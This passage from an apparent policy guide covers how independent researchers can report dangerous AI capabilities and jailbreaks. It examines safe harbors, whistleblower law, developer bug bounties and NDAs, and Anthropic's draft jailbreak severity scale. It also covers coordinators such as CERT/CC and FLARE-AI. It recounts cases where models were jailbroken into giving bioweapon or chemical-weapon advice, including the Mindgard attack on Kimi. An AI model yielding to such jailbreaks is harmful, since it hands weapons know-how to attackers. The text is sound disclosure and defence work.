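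That wording fits a leak of users' data well. A jailbreak can arguably count as a security flaw, since it defeats a safeguard. But a model that answers a biology question correctly, with no safeguard in the way, has no security flaw in the ordinary sense, and the people at risk may never have used the model. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Cohen and Sherrets recount in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that the company had earlier urged the department to extend it.

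The policy is an internal instruction that binds federal prosecutors. They must consult the department's computer-crime section before bringing any CFAA charge, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they intend to reject the section's recommendation. But by its own terms, the policy gives defendants no right they can enforce in court, and the department can rewrite it. It also covers only the CFAA, so it would not help with a charge under export or nuclear law.

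In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit to two further protections. A legal *safe harbor* would protect good-faith researchers from being sued, provided that they followed the company's disclosure policy. Researchers would also need a technical safe harbor, which would protect their accounts from suspension, because a promise not to sue doesn't restore access to someone the company has locked out. To limit misuse, companies could let universities or non-profit organisations vouch for researchers, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

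Longpre and Appel worded the condition more favourably for the researcher in 2025. Under their version, a company would commit not to take legal action unless there was evidence that the researcher had broken its published rules of engagement. The researcher would not have to prove good intentions first. Both proposals bind only the companies that adopt them.

HackerOne (2026), which runs *bug bounty* programs that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, published a standard legal commitment in January called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. It also agrees to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised research. HackerOne's guidance includes safety bypasses and unintended outputs in what researchers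 may probe, which is closer to capability reporting than the Justice Department's wording is.

HackerOne's AI safe harbor covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls, and adopting it doesn't open any more of them to testing. New HackerOne programs get the company's older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default, but each organisation must switch on the AI version itself. A researcher should read the safe-harbor text on the program's page, because the badge may refer to the older version. A dated copy of the text is also worth saving. HackerOne's guidance says that an organisation may not withdraw the protection retroactively, but the researcher may have to show what protection the organisation offered on the day of the test.

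A company's promise does not bind prosecutors, but it can weaken a hacking case, because they have to prove that access was unauthorised and the owner has said in writing that it was authorised. The Justice Department's policy rules out a charge of access without authorization if anyone entitled to give permission had done so. No company can give permission to break export law or section 58. The HackerOne promise also gives little protection to the hobbyist in Leeds, because the developer neither owns nor controls the hobbyist's copy of the model.

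Only legislation could bind companies that refuse to make such promises. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, asked Congress to add a safe harbor for generative AI research to the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. That bill would have protected research on social media but probably not on AI services. The proposal also called for a Defense Department bug bounty for security flaws in AI models to cover unsafe behaviour as well. Several companies had told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their practices until the government compelled them to, which is a good reason not to rely on voluntary adoption. The proposal itself gives researchers no legal protection, and it warned that an exemption from copyright law alone would still leave them exposed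 to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

### Would a safe harbor shelter attackers?

Someone seeking weapons advice from a chatbot can claim to be a researcher and may send exactly the same prompts as one. The worry is that a safe harbor would give such people an excuse if the company caught them and prevent it from closing their accounts.

Klyman and colleagues reply that safety testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway, and that a safe harbor protects only those who follow strict rules. The first claim is too strong, because although a hostile government may not need a safe harbor, a less capable attacker might benefit from an account that the company had agreed not to suspend. An honest researcher can also produce a dangerous transcript and lose control of it.

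Their second point is a good answer for legal protection. Courts and prosecutors judge a case after the event, when they can see what the person asked for, whom they told and what they did with the answers. Someone who tried to sell the material or extort money from the company would fail the test and lose the protection, so an attacker gains very little from the promise. The Department of Justice said likewise when it announced its policy that a claim to be doing research was "not a free pass" for people acting in bad faith.

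Protecting accounts is harder, because the company has to decide during the conversation, without knowing what the user intends. Longpre and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. Having a university vouch for people in advance keeps out most impostors, but it also keeps out hobbyists. Appeals are open to anyone but help only after the researcher has lost access. A company could use both, reserving advance approval for tests that would otherwise trigger a ban and offering everyone else a prompt review by a person. It could keep its safeguards on for both groups, because the model can still refuse to answer a question even if the company has promised not to punish the researcher for asking it.

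The objection is very weak for open-weight models. An attacker who has downloaded the weights needs no account or permission, so legal protection benefits only people who intend to report what they find.

### Why whistleblower laws rarely reach outsiders

Whistleblower laws mostly address a threat that independent researchers don't face. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, describe them as a form of employment law that stops employers from retaliating against staff. A hobbyist has no job at the developer to lose and instead needs protection against a lawsuit, a ban or a prosecution, which a rule against unfair dismissal doesn't provide.

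California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, offers only narrow protection. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, but it covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department may not be covered, and an independent researcher certainly is not. The law also creates a way for the public to report some incidents to the state, but does not give them the employees' protections.

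The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, volunteers, trainees, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees, and the EU's AI Act applies it to reports of breaches of that Act. The person must have learned of the breach in a work-related context. A paid red-teamer would normally qualify, and an academic who deals with a developer through their job might, but a hobbyist testing at home would not. A dangerous capability is also not necessarily a breach of EU law. The directive has not applied in the UK since Brexit, and Britain's own whistleblowing law protects workers.

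In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It was still a bill that June, when Wilson and colleagues urged Congress to pass it, so anyone hoping to rely on it would need to check whether it has since become law. Wilson and colleagues also argued that a good statute should cover contractors, subcontractors, unpaid advisers and interns. All of these people have some relationship with the company, which a third-party tester by definition lacks.

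Many reports, even from insiders, are unprotected because they don't allege illegal conduct. Forty-four US states protect some disclosures made in the public interest, but courts have required whistleblowers to identify a specific violation of a statute. Wilson and colleagues noted in 2025 that no US law specifically governed the development of dangerous AI. OpenAI employees who complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2024 had to frame their concerns as a matter of securities law.

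The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects any individual who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, whether or not they work for the company. The disclosure must be made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so the Act may not protect a researcher who finds a dangerous model but does not suspect a violation. It also does not protect disclosures to journalists.

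### What a statute would have to add

A law to protect people who report dangerous AI capabilities would first need its own definition of the protected activity. It could cover anyone who tests an AI model for such capabilities in good faith. This definition would not require a security flaw, an offence by the developer or an employment relationship, the three requirements that now leave most capability reports unprotected.

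The law would then have to block both civil claims and criminal charges. In the United States, that means barring developers from suing over protected testing under contract law, the CFAA or section 1201, and giving researchers a defence in federal and state courts. Wilson and colleagues propose that companies should not be able to enforce agreements that stop insiders from making protected disclosures, and the same rule could apply to testers' contracts. Researchers whose accounts are suspended would also need a right to a decision within a fixed time.

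None of the safe harbors described above covers possessing the evidence. The EU directive offers a partial model because it protects whistleblowers from liability for acquiring information, unless the acquisition was itself a crime. That exception would leave researchers unprotected under section 58, which makes collecting or keeping the information a crime. Parliament could instead add capability reporting to the reasonable excuses that the Act already names, provided the person stored the material securely and promptly offered it to an approved recipient. The US government could extend its export exception for vulnerability disclosure to reports about biological and chemical capabilities. The only lawful recipient of possible Restricted Data would have to be a government office.

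The law could withhold protection from anyone who tried a procedure the model described in a laboratory, attacked someone else's computer, sold the material or demanded money for it. Courts should judge researchers on what they knew during the test. Otherwise, a hobbyist who reports an alarming answer in good faith could lose protection because a specialist later finds that the answer was wrong.

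The hardest clause to draft would be the one on how much testing to allow. In its disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, Anthropic expects researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. If the same rule applied to capabilities, researchers might have to stop after the first alarming answer, before they could compare the model with a search engine to find out whether the answer matters. A better rule would let them ask as many harmless stand-in questions as the comparison needs, but end protection for anyone who keeps collecting hazardous detail after they have enough to report.

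## Reporting to the developer

The developer should usually be among the first to hear about a dangerous capability, even in an open-weight model, because the developer can still fix the next version and any service it runs. But the researcher has to reach someone at the company who can judge the finding, and most developers make that difficult.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading AI developers with any concrete route for reporting a jailbreak. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. Both have tried to report jailbreaks themselves and were dissatisfied with the process.

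### What each developer accepts

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a bug bounty for jailbreaks that produce weapons-related answers. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) covers only biological threats. Accepted applicants get a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a version of Anthropic's latest model with its live safeguards. They look for a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on a wide range of prompts, and can earn up to $35,000 for a new one. Anthropic has authorised this testing, so participants should be much less likely to lose their accounts than people who test without permission.

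In return, participants sign a *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA), a contract that forbids them to share what they find or learn. They may say that the program exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's express consent to disclose any jailbreak outside the program, even one the company has already fixed. Anthropic may share or publish their submissions indefinitely for its safety research and related purposes. OpenAI's NDA is similarly broad and covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it.

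Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks in its Fable 5 model has much looser terms. The company set it up after a reported jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to the model. The program doesn't pay for findings, but anyone can submit one without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers whose models it affects.

The table compares these routes with what other developers offer. The entries for OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI follow Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 account, so a researcher should check the current terms before sending anything.

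| Route | Who may submit | NDA | Telling governments or other developers | Who grades severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes | Needs OpenAI's consent | OpenAI, using a private rubric |
| Anthropic biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes | Needs Anthropic's consent | Anthropic, using a private rubric |
| Anthropic cyber program for Fable 5 | Anyone | No | Other developers allowed; no NDA prevents a report to a government | Anthropic, which has published a draft scale |
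| Google | Any user can flag a response in the product; the disclosure program excludes jailbreaks | None known | No known restriction | No published scale |
| Meta | Nobody; jailbreaks are out of scope | None known | No known restriction | No published scale |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Anyone can write to a safety email address; the bounty excludes model issues | None known | No known restriction | No published scale |
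| Moonshot | No published route known; Mindgard used email | None known | No known restriction | Moonshot, by internal review |

Google argues that a disclosure program is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. They also tried Google's alternatives. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. On the form for reporting unlawful content, Google warns that it may take no action. Neither option has room to explain how a jailbreak works. The thumbs-down button is usable for flagging a single bad answer, but it is a poor way to report a serious finding.

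Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not discuss Z.ai or DeepSeek, two other Chinese developers of open-weight models. If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that only OpenAI and Anthropic have a concrete reporting route, a researcher reporting to Z.ai or DeepSeek will have to look for a security contact on the company's website or the model's download page and, before sending any evidence, ask who handles safety findings.

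Outside ratings of developers' safety work are little help in choosing a reporting route. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026, although Google excludes jailbreak reports and the other two pay for them. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−.

All the dedicated programs are for jailbreaks, but many capability reports do not contain one. Suppose a researcher has used harmless stand-in questions to show that a model troubleshoots laboratory work as well as a specialist. No safeguard has failed, and the researcher has avoided the hazardous answers that Anthropic's biology bounty rewards. The finding may matter more than a new jailbreak, but it would not qualify. The researcher should send the short first message described earlier to the company's safety or security contact, say that this is not a bounty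 submission, and ask which team assesses capabilities.

A personal introduction may work better than any of these routes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings. A researcher without such contacts could ask an academic who has published with the company, or an organisation that tests its models, to pass on a request that the company assign a specific person to read the report.

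### How developers grade severity

Researchers in the two biology bounties cannot see the rubric that developers use to judge whether a finding counts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to grade findings low, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They add that one company may give its top rating to a finding that another treats as minor.

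For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Quartz (2026) reported. The levels run from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores four aspects of the jailbreak:

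- *Capability gain* is how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
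- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The four scores add up to a provisional level. The assessor may raise that level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. If developers applied the scale to published weights, most serious findings would qualify for a higher level because a fix would be unlikely soon.

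Capability gain has the most influence, because a score of zero on it makes the rating CJS-0 regardless of the other three scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been severe, but one that does so today rates CJS-0 because every scanner already detects the flaw. A researcher who wants a high grade therefore needs to show that other available models and tools cannot do the same thing.

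A jailbreak known only to a trusted reporter can score zero on discoverability, so it may get a higher total once someone leaks it. It is reasonable for the scale to measure present risk, but a finder should not take a low level to mean that the details are safe to publish.

The rule against lowering the total does not stop a company from scoring each part too low to begin with. Still, a developer that disputes a finding may be right. Anthropic tested the reported Fable 5 jailbreak against several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and said these models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. By mid-June Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who said the company was not paying her. She thought the model had worked as intended, according to an Atlantic article quoted by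 Willison (2026).

Moussouris' view carries some weight because she does not automatically side with companies. She built Microsoft's first bug bounty, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote her asking why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. But Anthropic chose her, and a researcher in its biology bounty has no right to a second opinion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose public rubrics and an appeal to an independent expert. Until those exist, a researcher who gets a low grade can ask which other models the company used for comparison and whether an outside specialist may read the submission.

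Researchers and developers sometimes disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* describes a researcher who publicly claimed to have broken the model's safety controls. Anthropic replied that the technique did not bypass its *classifiers*, the separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A researcher can avoid some of this argument by describing what the model did and letting the company decide what to call it.

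### Mindgard and Moonshot

Mindgard, the security firm that jailbroke two Kimi models, waited weeks for an answer from their developer. bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026) gives most of the dates:

- **July 2026:** Mindgard gets Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm to ignore their safeguards and give advice on biological weapons and assassinations.
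- **July 27:** It emails Moonshot.
- **About August 3:** It follows up and, by its account, again hears nothing.
- **September 12:** It publishes its findings in a blog post, 47 days after the first email.
- **September:** The BBC asks Moonshot for comment, and Moonshot then contacts Mindgard.

Mindgard probably tested both models on a hosted service, though the press reports do not say so directly. Moonshot released K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mindgard sent its first email on July 27, so it almost certainly tested K3 before it could download the model.

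The dates do not help with K2.6, whose weights were already public. But Mindgard also said that hackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code and connect to the internet, and ynet's *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת* specifies that the code would run on Moonshot's computing resources. Someone using a downloaded copy would run code on their own machine.

If the tests were on the hosted service, Moonshot could have acted on the results at once by tightening its filters or restricting what the model could run. Moonshot could also have changed K3 itself during the short period from July 16 until the weights were released. Mindgard's email came at the very end of that period. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot released the weights as promised.

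Mindgard's findings also fell into two of the categories that people tend to confuse in reports. The weapons advice came from a jailbreak. The possibility of running code on a company's machines is closer to an ordinary software vulnerability, which a security team is used to handling and can fix completely. A researcher who has found both should consider reporting them separately, so that a dispute about what the model may say does not delay repairing the server.

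Moonshot has since said that it welcomes outside scrutiny, is discussing the findings with Mindgard and is conducting an internal review. It also told Mindgard by email that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in its own tests. A model can refuse most ordinary requests and still be jailbroken. But Mint noted that Mindgard had not established whether the models' weapons advice would work, so Moonshot had reason to question how serious the danger was.

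ynet alone reports that Moonshot criticised the decision to publish. In its account, Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied that the company had known since July 27 and that the post left out the main details of the technique.

The delay is harder to interpret because none of these accounts explains it and the emails may have gone unread. bdnews24 mentions only the two emails, so Mindgard may not have tried another route. A researcher in the same position could also write to the company's security and press contacts, saying only that an urgent safety report is waiting to be read.

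### Why a report may get no answer

Barton-Cooper had a similar experience with xAI. In October 2025 he reported a universal jailbreak to the safety address the company gives for problems with its models. He attached screenshots of several harmful responses, including redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. By his account, he received only an automated reply.

This is one person's report about one company, and he does not say that a chemist checked the instructions. But a claim like that should at least have led someone to ask him for more information, and xAI had told people to use that address. His experience also suggests that researchers lose little by leaving the evidence out of a first message, since he sent screenshots and still got no answer.

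Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is one reason for such silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help prove negligence. If a company confirms that its model explains how to make a weapon and an attacker then uses that model, the victims' lawyers could use the confirmation as evidence against the company.

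Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to their models. OpenAI retreated after a public backlash, and Anthropic opposed the bill from the start. OpenAI's testimony is good evidence that at least one large developer worries about liability, but it does not show that any company has ignored a report for that reason. Reports could also go unanswered because teams are understaffed or inboxes are badly monitored, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that these may be part of the cause.

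Ignoring a report is also a poor legal strategy. The sender has a dated copy, which a court could treat as evidence that the company was warned and did nothing. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to invite reports, but would have much less reason to advise ignoring one that has arrived. A researcher can give the company more reason to reply by sending a clear, dated message that asks for a response by a particular day.

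A developer may reply to a report without agreeing to fix the problem. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many developers and has contacts at others, but Gleave says that companies dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for fixes and do not promise to act.

### What developers need to keep secret

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. If a jailbreak becomes public before the company has blocked it, anyone can use it to collect dangerous information. The questions in a biology bounty are a list of things an attacker might want to know. Participants may also see defences the company has not released, as they did in an earlier Anthropic bounty on unreleased classifiers. Anthropic has also argued that a well-paid official channel gives people less reason to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

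These reasons justify keeping the details from the public, perhaps for a long time, because a jailbreak that one company has fixed may still work on another's model. The other company needs to know for the same reason, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the current NDAs leave it unclear whether a participant may tell that company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share such information, but the finder cannot see whether the first company passed the report on.

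AI companies copied NDAs with no end date from software security, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Security researchers used to agree to an embargo of a few months and could privately warn other affected companies in the meantime, but open-ended NDAs have since spread through bug bounties.

They also think that Anthropic's NDA for biology and its openness about Fable 5 reflect outside pressure more than any difference in risk. Another possible explanation is that a weapons procedure stays dangerous after the company has blocked the prompt that produced it, whereas much attack code stops working once people update their software. That would justify keeping the procedure secret permanently, but not the fact that a model had provided it.

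Overly strict NDAs can lead to the publicity they are meant to prevent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead of agreeing to permanent silence. They also cite comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty, including one from a user with relevant interests who called the NDA "a lot to ask". Forum comments cannot show how many skilled testers stay away, but people who refuse to sign have no official way to report the same finding to OpenAI.

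Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs protect full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and could tell governments and other affected developers. An exception along those lines might read:

> Nothing in this agreement prevents the Researcher from reporting a finding in confidence to a government body responsible for public safety or national security, or to another developer whose model it affects. The Researcher does not need the Company's consent. The Researcher will use an encrypted route, share only what the recipient needs to assess and reduce the risk, and tell the Company within five working days. This exception continues after the program ends.

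The sentence about consent matters most, because a developer that can refuse permission can block the report. The researcher tells the developer after sharing the material, so the developer knows who has it but cannot delay the warning. The limit on what the researcher may share protects the developer's unreleased defences. Another company needs the jailbreak but not a description of the developer's classifiers. The exception could not override export or nuclear law.

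Researchers should not assume that an existing NDA contains such an exception. Before signing, a researcher who already has a finding should decide who needs to know about it and ask the company to confirm in writing that the agreement allows those reports. Otherwise, the terms of a bounty could prevent the researcher from warning anyone else.

### When to go elsewhere

A researcher who reports a serious finding in a hosted model need wait only a week for a reply from a person. The company may need months to fix the problem, but it can acknowledge the report and say who will read it within days. During that week, the researcher should try a second contact at the company. If other people already have the technique, or someone appears to be using it to plan an attack, the researcher should alert a government at once.

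If people have already downloaded the model's weights, the researcher has no reason to wait and should write to the other defenders the same day.

If the weights are due out soon, the release date sets the deadline. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported in October 2026 that Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November 4. The company had removed cyber-related data from the model's training and said this cut the model's score on an internal hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0%. Nobody has independently verified this result. A developer willing to do that before release might also act on a good report. But if a researcher wrote to the company on the day of the announcement and then waited 47 days to publish, as Mindgard did, the weights would by then have been public for about two weeks.

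A route can also fail after the company replies. The company may call the finding out of scope without naming another team, or refuse to read it until the researcher signs an NDA that forbids telling a government. It may keep asking for hazardous material through an insecure inbox. It may accept the finding but give no date for a decision. In each case, the researcher should set a short deadline in writing and approach someone else if the company misses it.

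When a company disputes how severe a finding is, it may have evidence the researcher lacks. If it explains what it compared and why the result seems minor, the researcher should check that reasoning before taking the matter further. If it gives no reasons, an outside specialist can judge the finding.

A researcher who goes beyond the developer at this stage can contact a coordinator, a government or another defender, and should decide separately whether to publish. They can send the same cautious first message, adding the dates they wrote to the developer and any replies they received. Someone who has signed an NDA should first ask the company for written consent and talk to a lawyer. The request can name the intended recipient and describe the danger in general terms, so that the company understands what it would be withholding, and from whom, if it refused.

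## Reporting through a coordinator outside government

A coordinator takes one report of a dangerous capability and passes it to everyone affected, whereas telling one developer does not warn the others. Ruth Appel, a Stanford researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), describes AI flaws as often "transferable", because systems with similar training data or designs tend to share them. Reporting to each company separately is slow. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

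A coordinator can also act on a finding that a developer ignores. When xAI left Barton-Cooper's jailbreak report unanswered, nobody else was handling it. A coordinator with the same report could have warned other developers and set a date for publishing an advisory, whatever xAI did. Coordinators matter even more for open-weight models, which have no single owner to warn.

### What CERT/CC accepts

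The best-established coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. It has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Its staff contact the affected companies, arrange an embargo and publish an advisory once fixes are out. Researchers submit reports through an online platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE).

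The institute also has an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that AISIRT and CERT/CC staff review AI reports together and, if a report warrants it, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. They can also publish a vulnerability note and issue a CVE identifier, a public reference number for a specific flaw, such as CVE-2021-44228 for Log4Shell.

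That process suits a bug that lets one user read another's chats, and may suit a jailbreak in a named product. CERT/CC may not accept a report that a model is good at dangerous chemistry, since its form covers any company's products but lists only vulnerabilities as in scope. Longpre and colleagues also note that machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, so it is hard to tell when a flaw is present or fixed. A public note naming an open-weight model with a weapons capability could help attackers choose a model. Before sending evidence, a researcher should ask CERT/CC whether AISIRT will take the case and whether it can warn companies without publishing a note.

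A capability report sent to CERT/CC may also have to compete for attention with a growing number of reports about ordinary software flaws. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes VINCE as the main disclosure tool of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI tools, also uses VINCE.

Several other organisations accept reports about any company's AI systems. The table uses the survey by Longpre and colleagues, who examined most of the forms in the second half of 2025.

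| Organisation | What its form covers | Required fields | Coordinates with affected parties | Has a route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 | Yes | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards and some incidents | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 7 | No | Yes |

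Most capability reports would count as hazards, and 0DIN is the only coordinator in the table that accepts hazards. It is a bug bounty platform for AI systems, so a researcher should read its terms before submitting. The two databases also accept hazards, but they exist to make reports public, so they are a bad first choice for a finding that attackers could use.

### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI is an open-source website that helps people write one report and send it to several organisations. Longpre, Zhu and their colleagues released it on 1 July 2026. They had surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that a researcher who discovered a flaw in several companies' models would have to give much the same information repeatedly in different formats. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Eight of the 12 systems coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report. Only CERT/CC's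 form and one of Google's asked whether the flaw was already public, although recipients said they needed to know this to decide which reports to handle first.

Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Others came from CERT/CC, CISA, incident databases and bug bounty companies. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They wanted a short form because they thought a long one would put people off, but the organisations that receive reports wanted more detail. The team compromised by requiring very little information and showing further questions only where earlier answers make them relevant.

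Reporters begin with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the reporter answers yes to the third question, FLARE-AI stops the normal submission and shows guidance on which authorities to contact. Otherwise, it uses the first two answers to classify the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, so the reporter doesn't have to know how these categories differ.

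The form has six required fields: an identifier for the reporter, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the date. The paper is slightly inconsistent about the identifier, because elsewhere it describes contact details as optional. The full form has up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, supporting files, plans for publication and separate severity ratings for individuals and society. Academics had asked for separate ratings because a problem that is minor for one user can be severe across a population. One label was changed from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original wording could look like a confession by the reporter.

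At the end, the reporter can download the report as JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information so that software can read it. A second version, JSON-LD, also links each label to a shared definition, so a program at CERT/CC could identify which entry names the model without staff retyping it. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the answers, and the reporter chooses which of them should get the report. The reporter can also download the file without sending it to anyone. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy.

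### How far delivery works

Most of FLARE-AI's delivery system was unfinished at launch. Zhu and colleagues called the site a demo and said it could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. To reach anyone else, reporters had to send the report themselves, using a file and a list of suggested recipients from the site. The site can therefore list a developer as a suitable recipient without sending it the report.

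Carnegie Mellon University confirms one working connection, to VINCE, which Software Engineering Institute engineer Greg Strom helped build. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the project as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to take part. A researcher who uses FLARE-AI should check for an acknowledgement from each recipient and send the file directly to any that do not reply. Even if a report isn't delivered, the site's directory of 15 reporting systems is useful because it explains when to use each one.

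### A chemistry finding on the form

Suppose a hobbyist downloads an open-weight model, Model Y, and gives it ten harmless laboratory problems in chemistry. A chemist marks eight of its answers correct. The hobbyist suspects that the same skill would help with something dangerous but has sensibly not tried to find out. The form might look like this:

| Part of the form | Hobbyist's answer |
|---|---|
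| Has it caused harm? | No |
| Could someone with bad intent use it? | Yes |
| Child sexual abuse material? | No |
| Reporter | A separate email address created for this report |
| AI system | Model Y, version 2, downloaded weights, unmodified |
| Type of flaw | The nearest option, with "dangerous capability" in the free text |
| Description | "A chemist judged eight of ten answers to harmless chemistry problems correct. I have not tested dangerous tasks or compared the model with a search engine. Please offer an encrypted route before asking for details." |
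| Impact | Physical harm, possible but not observed |
| Date | The day of the test |

The hobbyist can finish this in a few minutes without choosing between "hazard" and "vulnerability", and can send the same file to every recipient. In the optional fields, they can also say that nothing is public and list the organisations that already know. A coordinator can use these details to judge whether anyone needs to act today.

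FLARE-AI's categories fit the hobbyist's finding less well. Its types of flaw come from lists by OWASP, a software-security organisation, which cover problems such as prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of a model. A model that answers chemistry questions correctly has no such fault. Because the hobbyist said that someone with bad intent could use the finding, FLARE-AI will probably treat it as a vulnerability and show questions about an attacker's access and aims. Those questions suit an attack on an AI system better than the use of a model to plan an attack on something else. The paper describes no field for comparing the model with a search engine, so the hobbyist has to put that comparison in the description.

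Tracing modified copies of Model Y is harder still. If other people have published fine-tuned versions, the hobbyist would have to find and name each one. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work. Hugging Face, which helped develop FLARE-AI, could be a valuable recipient because its staff can look for related models on their own site.

### Weapons information gets no special handling

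The paper and its appendices describe special handling only for child sexual abuse material. They mention no warning, restricted version of the form or specialist recipient for information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. FLARE-AI can scan free text for personal data, but the paper mentions no scan for hazardous procedures. People will probably submit reports containing hazardous information anyway. In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, a WIRED article, Knight (2026) gives a chatbot that produces a bomb-making recipe as an example of what someone might report through the site.

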